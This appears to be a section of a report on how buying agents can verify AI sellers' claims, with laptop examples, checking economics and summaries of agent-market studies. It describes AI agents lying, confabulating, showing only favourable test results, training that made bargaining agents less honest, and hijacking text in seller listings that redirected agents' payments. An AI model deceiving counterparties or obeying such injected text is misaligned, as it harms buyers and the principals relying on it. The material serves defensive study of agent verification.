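All 10 lies that PCM accepted relied on stale evidence, which is genuine evidence of something that was true but has since changed. In five of them, the sender cited a software test that had passed, although the same test had failed after the code changed. In the other five, the sender had written a file twice and cited the first version. PCM worked as specified, because the cited events did happen and the protocol proves only that something occurred, not that it is still true.

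The same weakness affects web proofs. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest host could replay an old proof or show only the results it likes. A seller's agent could find 40 laptops in stock at nine o'clock and 30 at two, then send the buyer a valid proof of the first result. An agent that remembered only the first result might do the same by accident.

Ghosh suggests that receivers set a maximum age for evidence based on how they plan to use it, and measure age from the oldest record, since a sender can always add newer ones. They can also refuse anything older than the last known change or their own request. For the laptops, the buyer could insist on a stock check run after its request. The right age limit depends on how quickly the fact changes. Stock can change in minutes, but stored batteries lose capacity much more slowly, so a week-old battery test may be fine when a week-old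 stock check is useless.

For a later version of PCM, Ghosh has designed a form of evidence that includes every record from the agent's session since the event in question. This would stop an agent from leaving out a later check that returned 30, though each extra record would add roughly one kilobyte. It would not help if a different agent or a staff member had sold the ten laptops, because that sale would not appear in this agent's session.

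Even a fresh check can be out of date a minute later, so the buyer should also either ask the seller to reserve the laptops or get the signed promise to supply them.

### A true record of the wrong test

A record can be genuine, recent and independent and still not support the buyer's conclusion. PCM's proof that a test passed shows only that a particular command finished without an error. Ghosh points out that a command can do this without running the tests that matter, so he requires recipients to check the exact test against a list of tests they accept.

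Suppose an independent executor runs the battery diagnostics and logs the results. The seller's agent has six of the 40 laptops tested and reports that "the batteries tested above 90%". Every record is true, but 34 laptops remain untested. Or the agent has all 40 tested with a tool that reads an estimate stored in each battery, instead of measuring capacity with a full discharge. The records would be the same whether it chose that tool to save time or because the estimates looked better.

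The agent can also choose which results to show. If repeated tests of one battery give 88%, 89% and 91%, the agent can present only the 91%. PCM can't prove that no other test took place, because the sender decides which records to disclose.

The buyer can close most of these gaps by specifying the test before anyone runs it. The buyer should list all 40 serial numbers, name the method, set the earliest acceptable time and ask for every result. Software can then check the records against that specification.

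The executor can vouch for the reading that the diagnostic program returned, but not for which laptop was connected at the time. A mix-up is less likely if the program reads the serial number from the machine, but software on the seller's laptop would be supplying that number too. The buyer can be sure only if someone they trust handles the laptops.

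## When is it worth demanding evidence?

A buyer who wants to be sure about 40 batteries has to pay someone to test them, and testing some claims costs more than it saves. The calculations from here to the discussion of cheap talk apply standard economic logic to invented figures and do not come from a published study.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the buyer needs laptops that last a full working day and would have to replace each weak battery for $100. If "the batteries tested above 90%" is false for all 40 laptops, relying on it costs $4,000. Let p be the chance that the claim is false, d the chance that the check detects a false claim, L the loss from relying on one, and c the cost of the check. The check is worth running when

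p × d × L > c

With p = 5%, d = 0.9 and L = $4,000, the left side is $180. The buyer should pay for a test that costs $100 and skip one that costs $300.

The value of d depends on the kind of falsehood. Checking the agent's signature can't detect an invented battery figure, so d is zero in that case and the check is worth nothing.

The rule so far ignores true claims that the check wrongly rejects. Let f be the chance that a true claim fails the check, and G the value of the deal the buyer then loses. The rule becomes

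p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G

Suppose the deal is worth $1,000 to the buyer and the check saves $180 before counting the true claims it wrongly rejects. If it rejects 4% of true claims, these errors cost $38 on average, so the check is worth at most $142. If it rejects 20%, they cost $190, which is more than the check saves, so the buyer shouldn't run it even for free.

Both rules assume that the buyer would go ahead without a check. With these figures, that makes sense only if p is below 20%. At 20%, an 80% chance of gaining $1,000 exactly offsets a 20% chance of losing $4,000. Above that, a buyer who can't check the claim should walk away, so a check is useful because it lets the buyer accept good deals they would otherwise refuse. Evidence is worth most to a buyer who would be undecided without it. The check that rejects 4% of true claims is worth up to $142 at p = 5%, $688 at 20%,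 $416 at 40% and $144 at 60%.

The hardest number to estimate is p, because rates of lying vary so much between models and situations. It may be easier for the buyer to calculate the break-even value of p and then judge whether the true value is higher. For example, a $100 check with d = 0.9 and L = $4,000 pays for itself if p is above 2.8%.

### Spot checks deter liars but miss mistakes

Checks can also prevent false claims if the speaker expects them. Suppose that checks are perfect and the buyer checks a random share q of claims. A liar gains g if the buyer believes it and loses P if the buyer catches it. (P might be a refund, a lost customer or a forfeited deposit.) On average, a lie earns (1 − q) × g − q × P, which is negative when

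q > g / (g + P)

If a lie earns $200 when undetected (g) and costs $800 when caught (P), lying loses money on average once the buyer checks more than 20% of claims. A penalty of $3,800 would lower that threshold to 5%. With no penalty, the buyer would have to check every claim. If checks catch only 90% of lies, the 20% threshold rises to about 22%.

These spot checks work much less well against confabulated falsehoods. Suppose that in 1,000 deals, sellers' agents would lie in 100 and confabulate in 50. If the buyer checks just over 20% of claims, agents that calculate their expected payoff stop lying, and all 100 lies disappear. The 50 confabulations still occur, because the penalty doesn't deter an agent that doesn't represent its claim as false. The checks catch about 10 of them and miss about 40. Convenient guesses probably behave the same way, at least when the agent has persuaded itself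 that its guess is true.

Even deterring lies is less certain with AI agents than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes a liar that knows the odds of being caught and acts on them. A language model may have no information about how often the buyer checks, or its behavior may not change in response to a penalty that its principal pays. Llama-4-Maverick's false announcements in the Diner's Dilemma brought it no obvious gain, so it is unclear whether a penalty would have prevented them.

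### Do penalties make principals more careful?

One reply is that the principal will respond to the penalty even if the model doesn't. A firm that loses $800 whenever a buyer catches a false claim has a reason to give its agent better records, or to install software that checks the agent's claims against its tool results. This works only if the penalty covers mistakes as well as lies.

Economic theory gives the reply some support. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers an employer who can see a venture's profit but not how hard the worker tried. If higher profit is evidence of greater effort, the best contract pays more when profit is higher, even though luck also affects profit. By similar reasoning, it can make sense to penalise a firm for an honest mistake if careful firms make fewer such mistakes.

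How much the firm will spend on accuracy depends on whom its mistakes favour. Suppose first that a mistake earns the firm nothing. If the buyer checks 20% of claims, each mistake costs the firm $160 on average. Cutting mistakes from 50 to 10 in 1,000 deals would save $6,400, so the firm should do it if the work costs less than that.

But if a mistake overstates the battery figure, the firm gains $200 each time the buyer misses it. At a checking rate of 20%, the average gain is also $160, which cancels the average penalty. So at the rate that is just high enough to deter lying, the firm has no reason to fix mistakes in its own favour. If the buyer checks 30% of claims, each of these mistakes costs the firm an average of $100, and preventing 40 of them saves $4,000.

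The reply is therefore partly right. Penalties can give a firm a reason to make its agent more accurate, but when mistakes favour the seller, reducing them takes more checking or a larger penalty than deterring lies does. Some mistakes will also remain, because the firm will stop improving its agent when the next improvement costs more than it saves.

### Honest mistakes make the threat credible

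A well-known weakness of deterrence is that it can remove the buyer's reason to keep checking. If spot checks stop every lie and nobody makes mistakes, the checks never find anything, and the buyer can save money by dropping them. A seller who expects this has little reason to fear the checks.

A steady rate of honest error solves this problem because it gives the buyer a reason to check even if nobody lies. The $100 check pays for itself when more than 2.8% of claims are false, so if agents confabulate in 5% of claims, the buyer should check every claim. A potential liar then has good reason to expect a check.

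If agents confabulate in only 1% of claims, the check isn't worth $100 unless some sellers also lie. In the equilibrium of this simple game, sellers lie just often enough that 2.8% of claims are false, which makes the buyer willing to check some of them. Reducing honest errors from 2% to 1% would leave that total unchanged, because lies would increase by the same amount. Real buyers and sellers are unlikely to calculate this finely, but the example suggests that a market with very accurate agents could still attract liars if buyers stop checking.

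A buyer can also make its threat to check credible by programming its software to check claims at a fixed rate and telling sellers about it. Neither solution helps with claims that nobody can check. For example, frequent mistakes about stock give the buyer a reason to check stock, but don't make it easier to verify a rival bid.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that don't themselves affect the sender's payoff and that the receiver can't verify. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies. The more similar the two sides' preferences are, the more the receiver can learn.

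Suppose the condition of a batch of laptops is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The buyer wants to estimate it correctly, but the seller wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. If the buyer believed exact figures, the seller would add 10 to each. The seller can still credibly say "poor" or "good". *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), the notes for an MIT course, gives a formula that puts the boundary between the two at 30. The buyer then estimates 15 for "poor" and 65 for "good", the middle of each range. A seller with a batch at exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it gains nothing by switching words. If the seller wanted an estimate 25 or more points too high, the buyer would learn nothing from its words.

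Most sellers want the highest possible price whatever the condition of the goods. Wolitzky notes that when the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, the sender's messages are uninformative in every equilibrium. The claim "Another buyer has offered $500" comes close to meeting this condition. Sellers would like the buyer to believe it whether or not they have a rival bid, so a rational buyer should ignore it.

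Cheap talk can still be useful when a seller doesn't mind which product the buyer chooses. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, and the buyer wants at most one. The seller honestly reports which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A buyer's agent might learn something by asking which of two laptops is better, if the seller earns the same on both. But Wolitzky warns that results like this may not hold if the seller's preferences change slightly.

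The theory assumes that senders say whatever serves them, but several language models in KnownLieBench almost never lied, even when they had an incentive to. Unsupported claims from such models may be more informative than the theory implies, but only to a buyer who knows which model made them and what its instructions are.

### When silence gives a seller away

When sellers can prove what they say, they may still withhold bad news, but buyers can draw conclusions from what is missing. Economists call the result unravelling.

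In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) gives the example of a seller who can be vague about how many apples are in a box but can't lie. If the label says "at least six", the buyer should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. Grossman shows that even a monopolist who will never see the buyer again ends up disclosing everything.

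The same thing can happen with laptops. Suppose they come in four equally common grades, worth $480, $470, $440 and $430 to a buyer, and every seller can show a battery test for free.

| Step | Grades still silent | What a silent seller gets | Who now shows a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | $455, the average | The $480 and $470 sellers |
| 2 | $440 and $430 | $435 | The $440 seller |
| 3 | $430 | $430 | Nobody gains by showing one |

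The buyer learns every grade without demanding anything. It only has to assume the worst about sellers who stay silent, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

This depends on the buyer knowing that the seller has evidence to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers keep quiet about forecasts that would move their share price. In his model, a manager may have no information, and investors can't tell whether a silent manager has no information or is withholding bad news.

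Suppose that half of the laptop sellers have no battery test. The buyer can no longer assume that a silent seller has the worst laptop, because many silent sellers have good ones. Sellers whose tests show either of the two lower grades can stay silent too, and the buyer can't tell them from sellers with no test. Silent sellers then get about $448, which is $18 more than the worst laptop is worth. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case, in which a seller's test sometimes gives no clear result. A seller who learns that the product is poor stays silent, and the buyer can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive.

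A buyer can infer more from a seller's silence when more sellers have evidence. If nine in ten sellers have a test, only those with the worst grade stay silent by choice, and silent sellers get about $438. In trades between agents, few sellers can yet provide an attested tool output or a signed answer from a warehouse, so a buyer can infer little from missing proof. A buyer who assumes the worst will turn away many honest sellers.

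Unravelling also stops early if disclosure costs money. If showing a test costs $10 per laptop, the $480 and $470 sellers still do so. The $440 seller would keep only $430 after paying for the test, so it stays silent and gets $435. The same can happen when evidence would weaken a seller's bargaining position.

Sellers can also present evidence selectively. Milgrom points out that full disclosure requires the buyer to be able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". If the buyer can take in only a few of the available facts, the seller will report the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst fact it has seen. For example, if a seller presents two good audits out of a possible five, the buyer should assume that the other three were no better than the weaker of the two.

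If nobody can verify quality cheaply, a warranty can partly take the place of evidence. Grossman argues that a buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily see when it breaks down. Buyers therefore have reason to suspect a car if the seller offers less than a full warranty against breakdowns.

### Auditing only some claims

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two extremes of a continuum. Negotiating agents mostly operate somewhere in between. They make some claims that the other side can check and some that it can't, and nobody can afford to check them all. (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, turn this situation into a game for AI agents called MixTalk.)

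In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested partial checking with two GPT-4.1 agents. A trader proposed financial trades to a risk manager, which approved or rejected them. In one condition, the trader submitted only the trade. In the other, it added a short explanation and up to four structured claims, such as the trade's purpose and whether the risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited a random share of proposals and could check from one to all four claims. About half of the trades complied with the rules but came close to a limit.

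When the trader made no claims, the risk manager approved about 9% of the borderline trades when it did no audits and none of them when it audited every proposal. When the trader made claims, the risk manager approved more than 96% of them. At an audit rate of 30%, the two agents' combined payoff per trade was 1.61 with claims and 0.13 without.

This is good evidence that refusing unsupported proposals blocks legitimate trades when honest parties can't support them, since every rejected borderline trade complied with the rules. It is weaker evidence that structured claims help in general. The researchers instructed the risk manager to reject unclear proposals that lacked claims, which accounts for part of the gap. They also didn't test a trader that explained itself in ordinary prose.

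Bańka and Chudziak interpret the low number of approved trades that broke the rules as a sign that audits deterred the trader from lying. Their condition for deterrence has the same form as g/(g + P) if a false explanation takes as much effort to write as a true one. The table applies it to their three combinations of reward and penalty.

| Reward for approval | Penalty if caught | Audit rate needed to deter lying | Bad approvals with 30% audits |
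|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | At least 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | At least 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | At least 20% | 0.0% |

In the first two rows, lying should still have been worthwhile at the 30% audit rate, yet there were hardly any bad approvals. Bad approvals also stayed below 1% in runs without audits, so something other than the threat of audits probably kept them low. Perhaps the model didn't try very hard to cheat.

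The results for smaller audits have the same problem. Bad approvals were about as rare when the risk manager checked one claim (0.6%) as when it checked all four (1.0%), which the researchers take as a sign that light spot checks are enough. But the single-claim audits never found a fault, while the four-claim audits found one 26% of the time. The single-claim audits may still have worked as a deterrent, but this experiment can't show that they did.

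### Asking one question after another

A buyer can also divide a large check into many small ones. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions a language model about a claim that the person couldn't have worked out alone. They borrow from interactive proofs, a part of computer science in which a weak verifier tests a powerful prover by asking it unpredictable questions. Applied to the laptops, their procedure would work like this:

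1. The seller fixes the claim and the list of serial numbers, so that it can't change either later.
2. The buyer picks a laptop at random, asks for its battery record, and compares the answer with a source the seller can't alter.
3. If the check fails, the buyer rejects the claim. If it passes, the buyer multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by 1/s. Here s is the highest chance that a false claim could pass this check.
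4. The buyer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that it can tolerate. If it runs out of time first, it rejects the claim.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the prover answers. If the person checking sometimes makes mistakes, s has to be higher.

Suppose the buyer tolerates a 5% risk, so the score has to reach 20. If the seller claims only that more than half of the batteries are above 90%, a false claim has at most a 1/2 chance of passing each check. The score then doubles with each pass, so five passes are enough. If the seller claims that all 40 are above 90%, a single bad battery makes the claim false, and the false claim would still have a 39/40 chance of passing each check. The buyer would then need 119 passes, which is far more work than testing all 40 batteries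 once. Random checks therefore work well for claims that would be false only if many items were bad.

Asking more questions also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. If an honest seller's agent provides a usable record 99% of the time in each round, a true claim has at least about a 95% chance of surviving five rounds, but the minimum falls to about 30% over 119 rounds. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, the schedule must pass more than 300 checks before it can be accepted at a 5% risk of error.

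Splitting up a check helps when the full version is hard to do correctly. In another of their examples, a person verifies a matrix multiplication by redoing it in full or by running five small randomised tests that take the same total effort. Because the person may make a mistake, the full check could accept a wrong answer with a probability of up to 6.2%. The five small tests lower this bound to 3.3%, but they also lower the guaranteed rate of accepting a right answer from 93.8% to 91.1%. The advantage depends on assumed figures for how tiring each task is, and if the full check were half as demanding, it would also meet the 5% target.

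The guarantees don't extend to ordinary questioning. An agent's explanation can guide later checks but doesn't count as evidence. If a language model does the checking, someone also has to establish a limit on how often it accepts false claims, no matter what the speaker says.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questioned another freely, without the random checks or the scoring rule. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers and 67% of its right ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it 6% of the time. The figure was 9% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. But on the multiple-choice part of the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's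 wrong answers and only 25% of its right ones, so a buyer would have done no better there by relying on Haiku's approval than by ignoring it.

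## Do today's AI agents check what they are told?

In experiments, AI agents use checks when they know which ones are available, and some pay for too many. It is much less clear whether a shopping agent would ask a seller for evidence unprompted, because researchers have mostly recorded how agents haggled and what they bought.

### Spending a budget of checks

The best evidence on how agents use checks comes from MixTalk, the game that Mahmud and colleagues designed to mix checkable and uncheckable claims. A sender knows 12 facts (in small games) or 24 facts (in large ones) about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each scored from 0 to 4. The receiver has a tool for checking half of them. With a car, for example, it can check how complete the service records are but not whether the cabin smells. Each game has three steps:

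1. The sender chooses which facts to state and what values to give them, and adds a short written pitch. It pays a small cost for each claim.
2. The receiver reads the message and can run checks one at a time, up to a limit of two to four in small games and three to eight in large ones. Each check costs something, and some give unreliable results.
3. The receiver estimates every fact, including those the sender left out.

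The receiver's score is its accuracy minus what it spent on checks. The sender benefits when the receiver estimates some facts accurately and overestimates others. If a fully reliable check contradicts one of the sender's claims, the sender loses everything it earned from persuasion in that game.

Five models played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing at each size. The table shows how they did as receivers.

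| Receiver | Accuracy (small / large games) | Cost of checks (small / large) | Average score (small / large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.28 / 0.20 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.52 / 0.57 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.38 / 0.27 | 0.48 / 0.50 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.36 / 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 / 0.75 | 1.03 / 0.74 | −0.20 / 0.02 |

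The models were about equally accurate, so nearly all of the difference in their scores comes from what they spent. GPT-4.1-mini spent more than three times as much on checks as GPT-5-mini and learned no more. The weaker receivers in this game were bad at judging which checks were worth buying, rather than too trusting. GPT-5-mini, however, rejected more true claims than any other model.

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better senders tend to be worse receivers. Kimi-K2 was one of the two best senders but only the fourth-best receiver, while Gemini-3-Flash was a weak sender and a strong receiver. However, GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both roles, and five models are too few to establish a general trade-off. The result is still a reason not to choose a purchasing agent only because it haggles well.

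Gemini-3-Flash did poorly as a sender partly because it disclosed so few facts. Receivers became more pessimistic about the facts it left out and more sceptical of those it stated, much as the theory of unravelling predicts.

The researchers also tried to improve one receiver, Grok-4.1-Fast, without retraining it. They added two statistics about the best receivers to its prompt: how often those receivers checked each fact when the sender had stated it, and how much they usually spent. The prompt also suggested a spending cap 25% above that amount. The researchers measured the receiver's regret, which is how far it fell short of the best score that any of the five receivers achieved in the same game with the same sender. Worst-case regret is the average regret against whichever sender gave the receiver the most trouble.

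In large games, the new prompt cut worst-case regret by 23.6% and raised the average score by 6.5%. In small games, the changes were only 5.1% and 0.8%. Most of the gain came from lower spending on checks, which Grok cut by up to 18.7% without becoming less accurate. But the retest reused the senders' original messages, so senders could not exploit a receiver that checked less.

### What checking does to the sender

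Mahmud and colleagues also replayed the game under two other sets of rules, with Grok-4.1-Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When the receiver couldn't check anything, Grok made far more false claims. When the receiver automatically learned the true value of every fact that Grok stated, Grok largely stopped fabricating but left out more facts and mainly revealed the favourable ones. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate when it learned the true values automatically and least accurate when it could check nothing.

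This suggests that a buyer who verifies every statement about the forty laptops should expect to hear less about the bad batteries. However, the evidence is limited to one pair of models. The version without checks also made claims free, so the lack of checks may not explain the whole increase in false claims.

MixTalk also can't show whether agents would think to check without being prompted. The instructions tell the receiver what the sender wants, which facts it can check and what each check costs. A real purchasing agent may have to work all of that out from a sales message.

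### Bargaining with nothing to check

Negotiators often argue about things that the other side can't verify, such as the lowest price a seller would accept. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied this kind of claim in *Used Car Salesbots?*. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent, each with a limit price, negotiated over cheap items such as a kilogram of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. Depending on the run, both agents, one of them or neither knew the other's limit.

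Five models each bargained against a copy of themselves in 320 trials. A judge model, GPT-5.2, knew both limits and rated the agents on two scales from 0 to 4:

- **Honesty** ran from outright lies about the agent's own limit (0), through misleading claims that were technically true (1) and keeping quiet about unhelpful facts (2), to helping the other side even at the agent's own expense (4).
- **Credulity** ran from ignoring or questioning everything (0), through questioning claims that the agent couldn't verify (2), to complete trust (4).

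When only one agent knew both limits, its average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and the role. These agents regularly misled the other side but rarely lied outright. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, scoring between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity. The Claude and GPT agents were more sceptical when neither side knew the other's limit, scoring between 1.44 and 1.89.

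The informed agents nevertheless got the worse deals. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $1 for the rice and the buyer would pay up to $2, so an even split is $1.50. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average result corresponds to a price of about $1.29. The uninformed buyer tended to open with a low offer, and the informed seller conceded towards it. The buyers seem to have done well by bargaining hard rather than by seeing through the seller's claims.

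The study didn't compare honest and dishonest sellers in otherwise identical deals, so this doesn't show that lying doesn't increase a seller's earnings. In *PieArena*, lying was associated with slightly better results. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also found that each of the five models earned about half of the available surplus on average, however honest it was, but a model that plays both sides and almost always closes the deal will earn about half whatever it says.

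The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more from bargaining. The reward depended on the agent's share of the surplus and had no term for deception. They trained sellers with two methods against a buyer that stayed the same. In the setting used for training, prices rose by 35% of the surplus with one method and 47% with the other, while honesty fell by 0.44 and 0.72 points. With the second method, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

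Training buyers in the same way didn't make them more sceptical, and they became slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit. They also pushed prices down by about 45% of the surplus and became less honest. A single model trained to play both roles closed fewer deals and lost up to 14% of the available surplus.

According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the trained agents' messages stayed bland while their offers exceeded what the other side could afford. To avoid that kind of loss, a buyer needs a spending limit that its agent can't exceed, like the one in a payment mandate, rather than a way to detect lies.

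### Fake awards and invented customers

Sellers can also make impressive claims that a buyer could check in principle. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such claims in a simulated market, built mainly by Microsoft researchers, where customers' agents ordered food from Mexican restaurants or hired contractors. In some runs, one business's description included fake credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin Guide, or fake popularity, such as 50,000 satisfied customers. In others, it contained instructions meant to hijack the customer's agent. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

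Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash also mostly resisted them, although the strongest hijacking text affected Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable. Hijacking text often redirected all of their payments, and GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were particularly likely to pay businesses with fake credentials or invented customers. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little from these results about how often current models would fall for the same claims.

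An agent can also resist a fake award without checking it. The agents could search, send messages, make or receive proposals and pay, but they had no tool in this market for verifying a credential. An agent that ignored every award would do as well on this test as one that asked for proof, yet it would also ignore a genuine certificate for the forty laptops.

Another result suggests that many agents would not stop to ask for evidence. The models chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Even Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the false claims, always took the first proposal in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents settled for the first acceptable offer instead of comparing several. In such a market, a seller who takes a few seconds to attach a battery certificate could lose the sale to one who replies immediately without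 evidence.

### Do agents ask without prompting?

No published experiment seems to directly measure how often buying agents ask for evidence without being prompted. The closest is *BazaarBench*, where buyers could inspect goods after agreeing a price. Wang and colleagues describe cases in which a buyer's inspection revealed that the seller had already sold the phone on offer, or had never owned the vacuum cleaner. These cases show that agents sometimes use an inspection when the market offers one, but not whether an agent would request a battery certificate that nobody had mentioned.

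*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets for services such as repairs, where the expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs. When the same agents dealt with each other repeatedly, customers appeared to decide mostly by price. Experts lowered their prices, customers came back, and widespread fraud went largely unpunished. In one-off deals, customers often stayed away even when the prices gave experts no reason to cheat them.

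*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) also reports that sellers' agents exploited weaknesses in a reputation system. But the buyers in the study had to rely on sellers' advertised claims and reputations, so their purchases can't show whether they would have preferred evidence.

Until someone runs a direct test, a principal would be unwise to assume that its agent will ask for evidence. The simulated customers in KnownLieBench were more likely to look up the real policy when their prompts made them distrustful, which suggests that instructions affect whether agents check. A principal can therefore use its agent's instructions to specify what evidence to ask for.

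### A plausible claim can still be false

An agent that doesn't ask for evidence can still ask itself whether a message sounds right. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tried to detect offers that are too good to be true in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Their system turns a message into a formal proposal. It then uses CICERO, an AI trained to play the game, to estimate how well each player would do if the promises were kept or broken. It calculates three numbers:

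- **Bait** is what the recipient gains by following the proposal if the proposer keeps its promise.
- **Switch** is how much worse off the recipient is if it follows the proposal and the proposer breaks its promise.
- **Edge** is what the proposer gains if the recipient follows the proposal while the proposer pursues its own plan.

The recipient's expected result is u(x, y) when it does x and the proposer does y, and the proposer's is v(x, y). Bait is u(follow, keep) − u(own plan, keep), Switch is u(follow, keep) − u(follow, break), and Edge is v(follow, break) − v(own plan, break). A classifier combines these numbers with the wording of the message.

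The researchers tested the system on 1,000 messages between human players, who had labelled 80 of their own messages as lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, and missed the other 61 lies. Of the lies it missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal that it could evaluate.

For comparison, the researchers asked a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge the messages using the state of the board and CICERO's predictions. It flagged 45.5% of all messages and caught about 55% of the lies, only a little better than the roughly 45.5% it would have caught by flagging as many messages at random. Newer models could well do better.

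Diplomacy is also an easier setting for this method than most markets, because CICERO knows the rules and can estimate what each player stands to gain. With the laptops, an honest seller and a dishonest one both want the sale, and the buyer has the same amount to gain or lose from believing either. The buyer could use the three numbers to tell that the battery claim matters, but not whether it is true.

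Plausibility is an especially poor test for confabulated falsehoods, because a battery figure modelled on other listings will look normal. A strategic liar can also choose a believable number, and an honest seller with unusually good batteries may look suspicious. A buyer's agent can reasonably use plausibility to estimate how likely a claim is to be false and decide whether checking it is worthwhile, but not as a substitute for the check.

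The prompts in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) instruct a shopping agent to list specific ways its plan could go wrong before it acts, then query the shop to settle each one. They also instruct it not to treat plausibility or expectation as evidence. If no available query can settle a doubt, the agent defers judgement. This procedure checks the agent's own planned actions, but a buyer could adapt it to check a seller's claims.

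### Letting software check first

A buyer doesn't have to leave all of this to a language model. Many checks are simple comparisons, such as whether a signature is valid or two serial numbers match. Ordinary software can do these before the negotiating model reads the seller's message, and no sales pitch will change the result. For the forty laptops, the process could work like this:

1. The buyer decides in advance which claims need evidence, who must supply it and how recent it must be.
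2. When a message arrives, the software separates the structured claims and their evidence from the rest of the text.
3. It checks the signatures, dates and serial numbers. Where possible, it fetches the original record instead of relying on the seller's copy.
4. It labels each claim "proven", "unproven" or "failed", as in Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages protocol.
5. The negotiating model reads the message with these labels attached. Separate payment software refuses to pay unless every claim on the buyer's list has the label "proven".

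*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks claims about stored values differently from claims that need interpretation. If an agent claims that a stored savings goal is $20,000, software fetches the value and compares the two. If the claim interprets a document, the system gives a separate model only the claim and the cited passage. The system rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve. For the laptops, a separate model could judge whether an inspector's report supports "good condition" without seeing the sales conversation. This wouldn't help if the seller had written the report, and the cited passage could contain text meant to hijack the model.

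Checking first also limits what a hijacked agent can do. A message might lead the negotiating model to treat the batteries as excellent, but it can't change the label on the claim or make the payment software ignore that label. The software still needs careful design, because an attacker can exploit differences in how programs read the same text. Ghosh notes that one program reads the internet address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1, while another reads it as 127.0.0.1. His protocol accepts only text that every verifier will read the same way and marks other claims as unproven.

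The model still has to interpret ordinary language. If the seller writes that the batteries are "in great shape", it must decide whether this is a claim about capacity. The Diplomacy system had a similar problem. When researchers corrected its formal versions of the messages by hand, the share of lies it caught rose from 24% to 30%. A buyer can avoid some of these errors by requiring sellers to put important claims in a fixed format.

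Software can also spot a missing claim if the buyer listed it in advance. This matters because senders may respond to strict checking by leaving things out, as Grok did in MixTalk. But only a model or a person is likely to notice an omission that the buyer didn't anticipate, such as a seller's failure to mention that the laptops came from a flooded office.

The agent must also decide what to do about unproven claims. The rival bid of $500 will probably arrive without evidence, and the agent can ignore it, ask for proof or look for another seller. Ghosh's benchmark scored the checking software's verdicts, not what agents did with them, so it is uncertain whether a negotiating agent would give a claim labelled unproven the right weight or let a persuasive message override the label.

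## What protects the receiver when a claim cannot be checked?

The laptop seller's agent says that another buyer has offered $500 per machine. The buyer can't check this, and agents on Vending-Bench have made up similar quotes. But the buyer can ignore the claim, because the laptops are worth the same to it whether or not the rival exists. If the offer is real, the seller can accept it and the buyer may lose the laptops, so the buyer should decide in advance the most it would pay.

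Suppose the agent also says that the batteries will still hold 85% of their original capacity a year after delivery. No test can confirm this on the day of the sale. The buyer can't ignore the claim because, unlike the rival bid, it affects what the laptops are worth. But the seller could protect the buyer by promising to pay $50 for each laptop that falls short, since anyone can measure the batteries after a year.

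The same kind of promise is worthless when a seller claims to have a rival bid. Later events are unlikely to reveal whether the bid existed, so a lying seller would expect never to pay and would make the promise as readily as an honest one.

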